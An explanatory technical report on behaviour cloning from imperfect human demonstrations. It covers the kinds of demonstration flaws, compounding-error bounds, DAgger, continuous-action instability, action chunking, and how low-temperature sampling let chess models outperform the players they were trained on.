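# Learning from imperfect human demonstrations: when behaviour cloning works and when it fails

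## What is behaviour cloning, and what makes a demonstration imperfect?

Behaviour cloning is a way of training a machine to do a task from recordings of people doing it. The machine, usually a neural network, learns to predict what the person did next at each moment, and afterwards acts on its own predictions. Engineers have used the method to steer cars and robot arms and to play video games. Developers of language models also use it when they train a model on example answers that people wrote.

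Human demonstrations are rarely flawless, because people hesitate, drop things and disagree about how to do the task. Behaviour cloning has no built-in way to tell good moves from bad ones. It often works anyway, but whether it does depends largely on what kinds of flaws the demonstrations contain and how much good behaviour they include.

Take a person who folds T-shirts with a pair of robot arms, steering them by remote control. In the version of this task that Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) studied in *WARP-RM*, the arms must pull a crumpled shirt out of a bin, flatten it, fold in both sleeves, fold the shirt in half twice and move it to a corner of the table. At each moment the robot faces a *situation*, which here means roughly what its cameras show. The *action* is the movement that the person commands next. A *demonstration* is the recording of one attempt, a long string of situations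 paired with actions, and the *demonstrator* is whoever produced it. (Most of the literature says "expert", which is awkward when the person's skill is the very thing in doubt.)

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a flattened shirt, a policy might give a 70% probability to gripping the left sleeve and divide the rest among smoothing the cloth, waiting and other actions. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, and the *return* is the total reward over one attempt. If the robot loses one point for every second until the shirt is folded, a 50-second fold has a return of −50 and a two-minute fold has a return of −120. Other rewards are possible, and this one ignores creases. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a laundry-folding robot whose reward depends on whether each attempt succeeded, and they train a second network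 to estimate how many steps remain until success.

Behaviour cloning goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, without any human driving (*ALVINN*). In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), the network learned by watching a human driver and took over the steering after less than five minutes.

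### Two objectives, one without a reward

Suppose the recordings hold N pairs, each with a situation s and the action a that the person took in it. Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy's parameters, written θ, to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, so the formula is the average log probability of the recorded actions. The logarithm is zero when the policy gives the recorded action a probability of one, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The formula therefore penalises a policy most for ruling out an action that the person took.

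Reinforcement learning (RL) has a different target. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, define that target as the return a policy earns on average. Written out step by step, it is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\,\big]$$

In this formula, T is the number of steps in an attempt, r_0 is the reward at the first step, r_1 is the reward at the second, and so on. The factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less, and 𝔼 is the average over the attempts the policy would make.

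The reward r appears in the RL formula but not in the cloning one. To see the effect, suppose that in some situation the recorded people gripped the sleeve 70% of the time and paused the other 30%, and that gripping is always better. A policy that grips with probability 0.7 scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or about −0.61, on the cloning objective. A policy that grips with probability 0.99 folds shirts faster but scores about −1.39, so cloning favours the policy that pauses as often as people did. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) states this more generally. Maximising the cloning objective amounts to minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the human's policy and the robot's.

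Another difference is that cloning averages over situations that the person met, while RL averages over situations that the policy brings about. This is why a clone can suffer from compounding error, where small mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations in which it makes larger ones.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives practical reasons for learning without a reward function. A reward function is hard to write, an optimiser may exploit its loopholes, and a robot that learns by trial and error can be expensive or dangerous. Demonstrating a task is sometimes much easier than specifying it. For example, Gao and colleagues note that a person can immediately show how firmly to hold a wet cup but would struggle to put it into a formula. In behaviour cloning, researchers collect demonstrations, choose a model and a measure of error between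 predicted and recorded actions, and then minimise that error. For continuous movements, the measure is often the squared difference rather than a log probability, and this choice matters when demonstrators disagree.

### How demonstrations fall short

The simplest flaw is a random slip, such as opening the gripper too early and dropping the shirt. Pomerleau had to deal with slips from the start. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a later account of ALVINN, mentions "occasional momentary incorrect steering directions by the human driver". The network trained on a store of 200 road scenes, and 15 new scenes replaced 15 old ones in each round. Ten of the discarded scenes were those the network already predicted best. Pomerleau discarded the other five at random because the network could not learn to predict the driver's mistakes, and they would have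 accumulated in the store if he had discarded only the scenes it predicted best.

Researchers who want to control how many mistakes the demonstrations contain often create the mistakes themselves. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) adds random noise to the actions of a skilled policy. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) takes its flawed recordings from a policy saved early in training, on the grounds that a person who makes mistakes still acts better than chance. The second kind of data is probably more like real human demonstrations, because half-learned habits don't average out over many recordings the way noise tends to.

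Errors that many people share are worse than individual ones because adding more people's demonstrations doesn't average them out. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people outside their own field often hold the same misconceptions, so a majority vote among them can be wrong. Similarly, if the camera angle makes a collar look nearer than it is, every operator will reach short, and a thousand more recordings will repeat the error.

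Yu and colleagues found that slow demonstrations can make a cloned policy fail, even when every demonstration succeeds. They sorted successful shirt-folding demonstrations by duration. A policy cloned from the 2,427 recordings of up to 60 seconds folded the shirt in 20 of 20 trials. When they included recordings of up to 90 seconds, for 4,124 in all, the cloned policy succeeded in 2 of 20 trials. With recordings of up to 120 seconds, 6,473 in all, it never succeeded within the four minutes allowed. Each larger set contained all the recordings in the smaller ones, so adding more successful demonstrations caused the decline. The policies trained on the larger sets often got stuck making tiny adjustments until time ran out. Duration is a rough measure of slowness, though, because longer recordings contain more fumbles and retries as well as more waiting, and the experiment does not separate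 these.

A person can also react too slowly for the task, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes of environments that change rapidly. The recording then pairs the person's action with the current situation, even though the action was a response to an earlier one.

Skill also varies from person to person, and in a pooled dataset you can't tell who gave which demonstration. For *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) recruited five people aged 31 to 61 without a technical or gaming background, gave them a short tutorial and had them operate a simulated robot arm. Nobody asked them to make mistakes, but they made many because of unfamiliarity and fatigue. Many recordings were so poor that policies trained on them often never succeeded. The researchers then mixed these recordings with skilled ones (30 to 40 for a coffee-machine task) and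 removed the labels.

Some of the five volunteers left out whole stages of the task. Unlike recordings with slips, recordings of incomplete or failed attempts never show how the task ends, but they may still begin well. If a person flattens a shirt perfectly and then drops it, the recording still contains a good demonstration of flattening, which would be lost if every failed attempt were discarded.

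In other cases, each demonstration is correct but the demonstrations conflict with one another. Gao and colleagues describe people who pick up a cup, some by the handle and some by the rim. Both grips work, but a policy that minimises squared error aims between them and fails to get a useful grip. This sort of conflict may explain a result in *FoldNet++* (2026), a study of robots that fold T-shirts. A policy trained only on simulated, rule-based demonstrations succeeded in nine of ten real trials. Further training on 1,000 recordings by human operators, sampled evenly from start to finish, made it worse. The paper attributes this to the gap between how people move and how the scripted rules do, which is plausible, but there were too few trials to establish it. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) separates such differences of style from a more severe case, in which demonstrators pursue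 different goals. Two people who fold in different orders can both be doing the same task correctly, but if one is folding for a suitcase and the other for a shop display, they are demonstrating different tasks.

The last flaw is that the demonstrator may act on information missing from the recording. A person standing beside the robot may notice that the shirt's hem has caught under the table's edge, where the cameras cannot see it, and lift the cloth before pulling. The action is correct, but the data doesn't include the reason for it, so the policy can learn only that people sometimes lift the cloth for no apparent reason. Weight and friction cause the same problem because cameras record neither. Theoretical work often leaves this problem out. Amin and colleagues assume for simplicity that the robot's observation contains everything relevant, and say in a footnote that this is not true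 in general.

### What the recordings need to contain

Gammelli and colleagues write that imitation learning assumes "optimal, or at least good, behavior" from the demonstrator. Optimality is a much stronger requirement than good behavior. In practice, people who use cloning rely on a looser assumption, that the demonstrations contain desirable patterns, which can mean at least four things.

The strongest assumption about the demonstrator is that they act optimally. If they do, the learner just has to copy them accurately, and the only concern is whether there are enough recordings to do that.

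Under a weaker reading, demonstrators can make mistakes, but the best action is still the most common one in each situation. This also requires a way to favour the most common action instead of reproducing the whole spread of actions. One such method is low-temperature sampling, which chooses a model's most probable actions more often than their learned probabilities dictate. The best action does not need a majority. If 30% of people grip the hem and the other 70% are split evenly among ten different mistakes, each mistake accounts for only 7%, so gripping the hem is by far the most common action.

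Sojib and colleagues make a similar assumption, that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. The two assumptions differ because most demonstrators can be good overall and still go wrong at the one difficult part of a task. Pauses also distort the count of actions. At ten recorded actions a second, a five-second pause adds fifty examples of keeping still in nearly the same situation, while the grip that ends the pause adds one or two. The most common recorded action can therefore be to do nothing, even when every demonstrator is competent and every attempt succeeds. Good demonstrations are also not always the majority. *Imitating the Imperfect* took a method that assumes a good majority and tested it on data in which at least half of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The method became less reliable at identifying the good ones.

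An even weaker claim is that the best action appears at least sometimes. The learner can then no longer identify that action by how often it appears, so it needs some signal of quality, such as a reward, a ranking or a label from a person who watched. Gammelli and colleagues describe the crudest use of such a signal, which is to rank the recordings by return, keep the top few per cent and clone those.

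On the weakest reading, we can assume only that the demonstrations contain useful fragments, such as a cleanly folded sleeve in one and a good final fold in another. Some situations may have no good example at all. Learning then also requires a method that judges recordings piece by piece and joins the good pieces into a complete performance. Sojib and colleagues judge the pieces by cutting each demonstration into stages and dropping the stages that stray furthest from the usual pattern. *LOPAL* (2026) also joins the good pieces. It stores a local quality score with each demonstrated movement and generates new movements that follow whichever demonstration was best at that point, so the result can be better than any single recording.

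Gao and colleagues observe that if nobody ever managed to insert the cup, more recordings of failure may not show the adjustment that would have worked. Finding it then requires new attempts or new demonstrators.

A learner that combines parts of different demonstrations might surpass every demonstrator, which conflicts with the usual account of imitation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call this a common point of confusion and say the learner is "not in general intended to outperform the expert", though they list exceptions. Amin and colleagues say more bluntly that imitation policies are at best as good as their demonstrations. Yet the chess models in *Transcendence* (2024) beat the players they had copied when the models used low-temperature sampling. Part of the disagreement is over what "as good as the demonstrations" means. The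 meaning is fairly clear with one demonstrator, but with a hundred people of mixed skill it could be as good as their average attempt, the best person among them, or a combination of everyone's best moments that nobody ever performed. Experiments are needed to find out which of these a copy can reach.

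## Why is copying a demonstrator different from maximising reward?

A cloned policy can miss the best possible return because the demonstrator was not very good, because the copy is inaccurate, or both. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π. If π* is the best possible policy, π_D is the demonstrator's policy and π̂ is the copy, the total shortfall splits exactly in two:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_D)}_{\text{demonstrator's shortfall}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_D)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{copying shortfall}}$$

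More recordings of the same demonstrator shrink the gap between the copy's performance and the demonstrator's, but not the gap between the demonstrator's performance and the best possible, because an exact copy, mistakes included, scores best on the cloning objective. Adding recordings from other people also changes the second gap, because the model is then trained to match the average behaviour of the whole group.

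Suppose a task has ten moments at which an error causes the attempt to fail, and the errors are independent. A demonstrator who errs 2% of the time at each moment succeeds in 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, of attempts. A copy that errs 3% of the time succeeds in 0.97¹⁰, or 73.7%, which is 26.3 percentage points short of a perfect policy. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would recover 8.0 of those points but still fail in 18.3% of attempts, however many recordings it was trained on.

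Real errors are often not independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, describes independent errors as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", partly because failures can cluster at one stage of a task. If all the demonstrator's errors fell in the same 2% of attempts, perhaps when they were tired, the success rate would be 98% instead of 81.7%.

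### Harmless and fatal choices

The performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives the copying shortfall as a sum over individual actions. Imagine that the copy starts an attempt and hands over to the demonstrator partway through. Delaying the handover by one step lets the copy choose one more action, and the return changes by however much better or worse that action is than the demonstrator's usual behaviour there. Moving the handover from the start of the attempt to the end, one step at a time, turns the demonstrator's return into the copy's. The copying shortfall is the sum of all these changes:

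$$J(\pi_D)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[V^{D}(s_t)-Q^{D}(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here V^D(s) is the expected future return if the demonstrator takes over in situation s. Q^D(s, a) is the expected future return if the copy takes action a in s before the demonstrator takes over. The average is over the situations the copy reaches and the actions it takes in them.

In the example, only the ten fatal moments contribute to the sum. At the first one, the copy's extra 1% chance of error lowers the success rate by 0.83 percentage points, because the demonstrator would get through the other nine 83% of the time. At the last one, it lowers the rate by 0.76 points, because the copy gets that far only 76% of the time. The ten reductions add up to the 8.0 points.

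The cloning objective contains neither V nor Q, so it ignores how much an error lowers the expected reward. Suppose the demonstrator folds the left sleeve first in half of attempts and the right sleeve first in the rest, and the order doesn't affect the result. A copy that folds the left sleeve first 60% of the time adds about 0.020 to its expected cloning loss (the negative log probability of the recorded actions, summed over an attempt). Erring 3% of the time instead of 2% at each of the ten fatal moments adds at most 0.019 in total. Correcting the sleeve order therefore reduces the loss about as much as correcting the extra errors, even though only those errors affect the success rate, lowering it by 8 percentage points.

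Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, give a more extreme case. Their demonstrator chooses at random between two equally good actions. A copy that always picks the same one disagrees with the demonstrator half the time but loses no return.

Language-model agents have the same problem. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, notes that when a model learns from complete responses, the loss weights every token (a word or piece of a word) equally, whether it belongs to the executed action or to filler in the reasoning before it.

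The weighting matters when limited data or model capacity makes the copy imperfect, because it affects which errors remain. A policy that matched the demonstrator's probabilities exactly would have no copying shortfall, whatever the weighting.

### How small mistakes compound

The lemma counts the copy's errors in the situations the copy itself reaches, but training measures its errors only in situations the demonstrator reached. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much worse the copy can perform because of this mismatch.

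Suppose an attempt has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. For simplicity, assume the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. Let ε be the copy's average error rate per step, measured in situations the demonstrator encounters. Until its first error, the copy does what the demonstrator would do, so it stays in those situations. The chance that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most the error rate measured for that step.

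After an error, the copy may be somewhere that no recording covers. In the worst case it never recovers and pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, which makes T − t + 1 in total. If the error rate is the same at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(T+(T-1)+\dots+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

An early error does more damage than a late one. If the average error rate is ε per step over T steps and all the errors fall on the first step, that step's error rate is Tε. Each error can lose up to T units of reward, so the limit on the total loss rises to T²ε. This is Ross and Bagnell's bound, which holds however the errors are distributed, and some tasks reach it. For a fixed ε, doubling the length of a task quadruples the bound.

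The bound describes the worst case, but two experiments with video games show the same mechanism. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) had a person steer a kart around a track that floats in space, and trained a simple linear policy to predict the steering from the game's images. The cloned policy kept falling off the track, and training on more laps did not help. Most of the person's laps were very similar, so they contained little about how to recover from a mistake.

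In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The cloned policy often ended up there and stayed stuck. Again, adding more demonstrations did not help.

### DAgger: labelling the copy's own situations

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is to collect the demonstrator's answers in the situations that the copy gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds:

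1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would take in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything and return to step 2.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can share control so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach. At the end, the algorithm keeps the policy that did best in validation.

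The performance difference lemma shows why this helps. Suppose a policy has error rate ε in the situations it reaches, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the demonstrator handles the rest of the attempt. Each of the T steps then adds at most uε on average, so the extra cost is at most uTε. Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough data in each round, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is within a constant of such a bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

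The size of u depends on how easily the demonstrator can recover. For a task of 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the limits are:

| Case | Most extra cost, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Cloning, errors spread evenly over the steps | 2.1 |
| Cloning, all errors on the first step | 4.0 |
| DAgger, an error costs one step (u = 1) | 0.2 |
| DAgger, an error costs five steps (u = 5) | 1.0 |
| DAgger, an error is irreversible (u = 20) | 4.0 |

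The DAgger rows leave out the added constant. The comparison also somewhat favours DAgger, because the 1% error rate is measured in the demonstrator's situations for cloning but in the copy's situations for DAgger, and the copy's situations may be stranger and harder to learn. If an error is irreversible, as when a robot drops a glass, DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

In the kart game, each round added about one lap of data, or 1,000 images. After 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where stages averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units, the better versions of DAgger got about 3,000 units through a stage, much further than plain cloning.

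DAgger is harder for a person than giving an ordinary demonstration. They have to say how they would steer a kart that is already sliding towards the edge, a situation they might never have got into. If the policy is driving, they also can't feel how the kart responds to their own steering. Their answers may well be worse than their normal driving, a problem that didn't affect the planning program in the Mario experiment. In robotics, people often take over the controls and correct the robot instead.

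Even with perfect answers, DAgger can only bring the learner closer to the demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator always takes corners too slowly, DAgger collects more examples of slow cornering. Its labels also don't record which mistakes are serious. A later extension, *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014), also uses information about the cost of actions, which someone or something has to supply.

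### When cloning avoids the dependence on task length

For years, researchers took the T² bound as evidence that cloning is poorly suited to long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions the length of the task does not matter at all. They studied cloning with the log loss, the version used throughout this report and in most language-model training. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

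$$J(\pi_D)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the range of the total return and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. Similar results hold for infinite sets of policies. T does not appear in the bound. Suppose a learner chooses among a million policies, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and δ is 5%. With 1,000 demonstrations, the copy's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether an attempt has 20 steps or 2,000.

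The proof compares the copy and the demonstrator over whole attempts instead of single steps. If they agree throughout an attempt, they get the same return. The copying shortfall is therefore at most R times the probability that they disagree anywhere in an attempt. We can measure that probability with either one in control, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. The mismatch between training situations and the copy's own situations therefore doesn't affect the bound.

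The log loss helps because it adds up the log probabilities of the actions in a recording, and so scores the recording as a whole. Minimising it keeps the probability that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator at any point in an attempt roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who took a per-step error rate as given and asked how much harm it could do, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how many demonstrations a learner needs.

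Their result depends on several conditions:

- The learner's set of policies must include the demonstrator's policy.
- The policy must share its parameters across steps, as neural networks usually do, so that a longer task does not mean more to learn.
- The total return must stay within a fixed range as the task gets longer. If every step can earn up to one point, R grows with T and so does the bound, though only linearly.

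The learner's set of policies can easily fail to include a human demonstrator's policy. For example, if someone reacts to a snagged hem outside the cameras' view, no policy based only on the camera images can match theirs. The shortfall can then depend on task length again. If even the best available policy makes errors at some rate per step, the worst-case shortfall of cloning by counting errors includes that rate multiplied by the task length. The log loss keeps its advantage only if the best available policy is close to the demonstrator's in a stricter sense.

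Foster and colleagues designed their experiments to satisfy this condition. The demonstrators were mostly neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each copy had the same architecture as its demonstrator. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game *Beamrider*, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow when a model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, but longer sequences also seemed to need a more complex policy, which is consistent with the theory.

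Under these conditions, no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning for every set of policies, even if mistakes are easy to correct. DAgger can still be much better in particular cases. Foster and colleagues give a two-step task where the demonstrator's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to repair at the second step. Cloning has to learn the first action, but DAgger can learn the repair instead. The comparison also depends on how the demonstrator's time is measured. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual labelled situations instead of whole attempts, and proves that a version of DAgger that asks for one label per round can then beat cloning, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from.

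### Imperfect demonstrators are also harder to copy

The bound above assumes a perfectly consistent demonstrator. For demonstrators whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues proved a bound whose main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}\big[(V^D(s_t)-Q^D(s_t,a_t))^2\big]$$

σ² measures how much the demonstrator's inconsistency affects the return. Occasional fatal errors add to it, but switching between equally good sleeve orders does not, because V and Q are then equal. In the ten-moments task, σ² is 0.817 × 0.183, or about 0.15, if the demonstrator's errors are the only source of randomness. It is zero for a demonstrator who never makes errors.

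When this term dominates, halving the copying shortfall takes about four times as many demonstrations, rather than the twice as many needed with a consistent demonstrator. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) proved in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* that letting the learner practise without a reward does not remove this difference. Practice can still help if the set of possible rewards is simpler than the set of possible policies, because the learner then only has to identify the reward from the demonstrations.

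Syed and Schapire had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If the demonstrator is near-optimal, halving the copy's error rate halves the part of their bound that comes from copying errors. For an arbitrary demonstrator, the error rate has to fall to a quarter of its value for the same reduction. Random, consequential mistakes therefore lower the return that a perfect copy would earn and increase the number of recordings needed to get close to that return.

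### Continuous movements

Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, but a robot arm can move by any distance. The argument about whole attempts fails for the arm, because a copy that moves 2.01 centimetres instead of 2.00 disagrees with the demonstrator. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie formalise this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) with the simple problem of learning a smooth curve from n exact samples. The average error can fall to about 1/n, but the chance of matching the curve exactly at a new point can stay at zero.

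They then proved that errors can grow exponentially, even in a system where any small disturbance quickly fades by itself. In their construction, when the copy performs a task of T steps, its error is at least proportional to 1.05^T times its error in situations the demonstrator encountered, up to a cap. That factor is about 2.7 for 20 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result applies to any method that learns from recordings alone and produces a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. That includes offline reinforcement learning, which trains on fixed recordings with rewards attached, so knowing the reward does not solve the problem.

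The difficulty comes from not knowing how the system responds to corrections. Suppose a robot drifts slightly off course, and each step multiplies the drift by either 1.1 or −1.1. The demonstrator never drifted, so the learner can't tell from the recordings which multiplier is right. A smooth policy corrects a small drift by roughly k times its size, so the drift is multiplied by 1.1 + k or −1.1 + k. Whatever k is, one of these has a magnitude of at least 1.1, and in that case the drift grows exponentially.

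The system in this simplified version is unstable. The full proof uses a stable two-dimensional system, where doing nothing would be safe but would not match the demonstrations. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, cloned policies eventually strayed further than a policy issuing random commands. The cloned policies also performed worse as training went on, even though their validation loss (the prediction error on held-out recordings) fell.

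This exponential growth is also a worst case. The walking task that Foster and colleagues used has continuous actions, yet the copies did not get worse on longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify conditions that prevent exponential growth. One is that the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, for example because small random disturbances push the demonstrator off course and the recordings include the corrections. For a robot, a demonstrator who drifts slightly and recovers well may therefore be more useful than one who never leaves the ideal path. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, errors can grow as fast as 2^T for any learner that has only the demonstrator's recordings.

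*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) narrows the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic results. It studies robots whose movements are rounded to a finite set, which lets a model predict them like words. It proves that the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with task length if the system is stable and the probabilities of the rounded actions change gradually from one situation to the next. The second condition is stricter than the smoothness in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, so the two results are compatible.

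Another approach is action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before taking a new observation. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) proved that, under their assumptions, the worst-case growth falls from 2^T to about (k + 1)^(T/k) when the policy carries out k actions at a time. For 20 steps, chunks of ten reduce it from about a million to 121. On 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, chunking raised the average success rate from 68.9% to 89.2%.

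Lazzati and colleagues found that having fewer decisions to get wrong is not the main reason chunking helps. A policy that chose every action separately, using an observation from several steps earlier, succeeded 94.0% of the time. The robot has had less time to drift when an older observation is recorded, so that observation looks more like the training data. Older observations also make people's pauses easier to predict, so the improvement comes only partly from reducing compounding errors.

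In practice, compounding error seems to matter more when there is less data. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), it played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. The number of actions a policy should carry out between observations depended less on compounding error than on whether the demonstrator's actions were based on more than the current situation.

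Many robot arms have a controller that turns the policy's target positions into motor forces, and its settings also affect how often the policy fails. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) showed that a stiff, lightly damped controller can amplify the policy's errors more than a soft, heavily damped one. Engineers who compare controller settings by validation loss alone can therefore choose the one that fails more often.

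## When can a copy outperform the people it learned from?

The copying shortfall, which is the demonstrator's return minus the copy's, can be negative. A copy that leaves out some of a person's mistakes does better than that person, and a copy of many people might do better than any of them. *Transcendence*, the study of chess models mentioned earlier, works out when this can happen. It defines a model as transcending its demonstrators only if the model's average reward is higher than the best demonstrator's.

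### An exact copy of a group is only average

Suppose k demonstrators contribute equally to the data in every situation, and a model has so much data that it reproduces their pooled behaviour exactly. The probability it gives to each action is then the average of the k people's probabilities. Sampling from that average is equivalent to picking one of the k people at random and letting them act. If R(f) is the average reward of a policy f, f_i is the policy of demonstrator i and f̂ is the copy, then

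$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

The copy's reward is an average of the demonstrators' rewards, so it never exceeds the best demonstrator's. The proof treats each decision separately and measures reward in a fixed set of situations, so it does not account for compounding error. It also assumes that the demonstrators contribute equally in every situation, which real people rarely do.

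### Low-temperature sampling as a vote

The proof applies to a copy that chooses actions as often as it learned them. Low-temperature sampling usually works by raising each learned probability p(a) to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_\tau(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the most probable action takes all the probability.

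Suppose 40% of players choose the best move in a chess position and the other 60% split evenly among six worse moves, 10% each. Sampling from an exact copy of these players finds the best move 40% of the time, but always taking the copy's most common move finds it every time. If the 60% all chose the same wrong move instead, taking the most common move would never find the best one, while sampling would still find it 40% of the time.

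| Temperature | Best move chosen, errors scattered | Best move chosen, error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Taking the most common action works like a vote among the demonstrators. It makes shared errors more frequent, and where most of the recorded actions are pauses, the policy can stop and never move again.

A copy that plays the most common move in each position can beat the best player only if the best moves come from different players in different positions, or from players who each find them only some of the time. If the same 40% of players find the best move in every position, the copy only matches them, even if that move is always the most common.

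*Transcendence* proves that both of these cases work. For example, a single player might pick a random move nine times out of ten and the best move otherwise. With 20 legal moves, they pick the best one with a probability of 14.5% (10% plus a twentieth of 90%) and each of the others with a probability of 4.5%. Their most common move is therefore always the best one, even though they play badly overall.

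The other proof concerns several players with different strengths. Suppose there are five equally common types of position, each with 20 possible moves. Each of five players is perfect in a different type and plays randomly in the rest, so each finds the best move 24% of the time. In any position, one player is sure to choose the best move and the other four have a 5% chance each. The best move therefore makes up 24% of the players' combined choices, and each other move makes up 4%. A copy that always plays the most common move is right in every position, so it outperforms all five players.

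If always taking the most common action (temperature zero) earns more reward than the best demonstrator, then sampling at any sufficiently low temperature does too, because the reward changes smoothly as the temperature falls.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, the researchers trained networks with 50 million parameters on games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. The networks learned to predict the written record of each game, one character at a time. The records included the moves and the final result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers capped the ratings of the players in each model's training data at 1000, 1300 or 1500.

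Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper also gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed its cap. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap at any temperature.

The researchers also looked at where the improvement came from, using 100 games between the 1000 model and the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For each move the model made at low temperature, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.80% to 39.95%. The chance changed little in many positions, but in some it rose by more than 5 points. This fits the earlier example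 of a task with ten fatal moments, where a few decisions determine the result.

At low temperature, the model's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. They still differed from it in most positions, so much of the model's advantage probably came from avoiding blunders.

The researchers suggest that the 1500 model gained nothing because the mistakes of the players it learned from were not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. To support this, they measured how much players' choices varied in common positions, and found the most variety among players rated below 1000 and the least among those rated below 1500.

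That evidence is suggestive but limited. The measure covers only positions that occur more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. It also counts a choice between two good openings as variety, even though neither choice is an error to remove. With only three models, other explanations remain possible. For example, a small network that is never shown the board might have difficulty playing much above 1500, whoever it learns from.

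Lower temperatures also improved the answers of language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on a reading-comprehension test. This supports the idea that low temperatures remove errors, but the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text. The researchers also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a skilled person could not.

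### Learning from specialists

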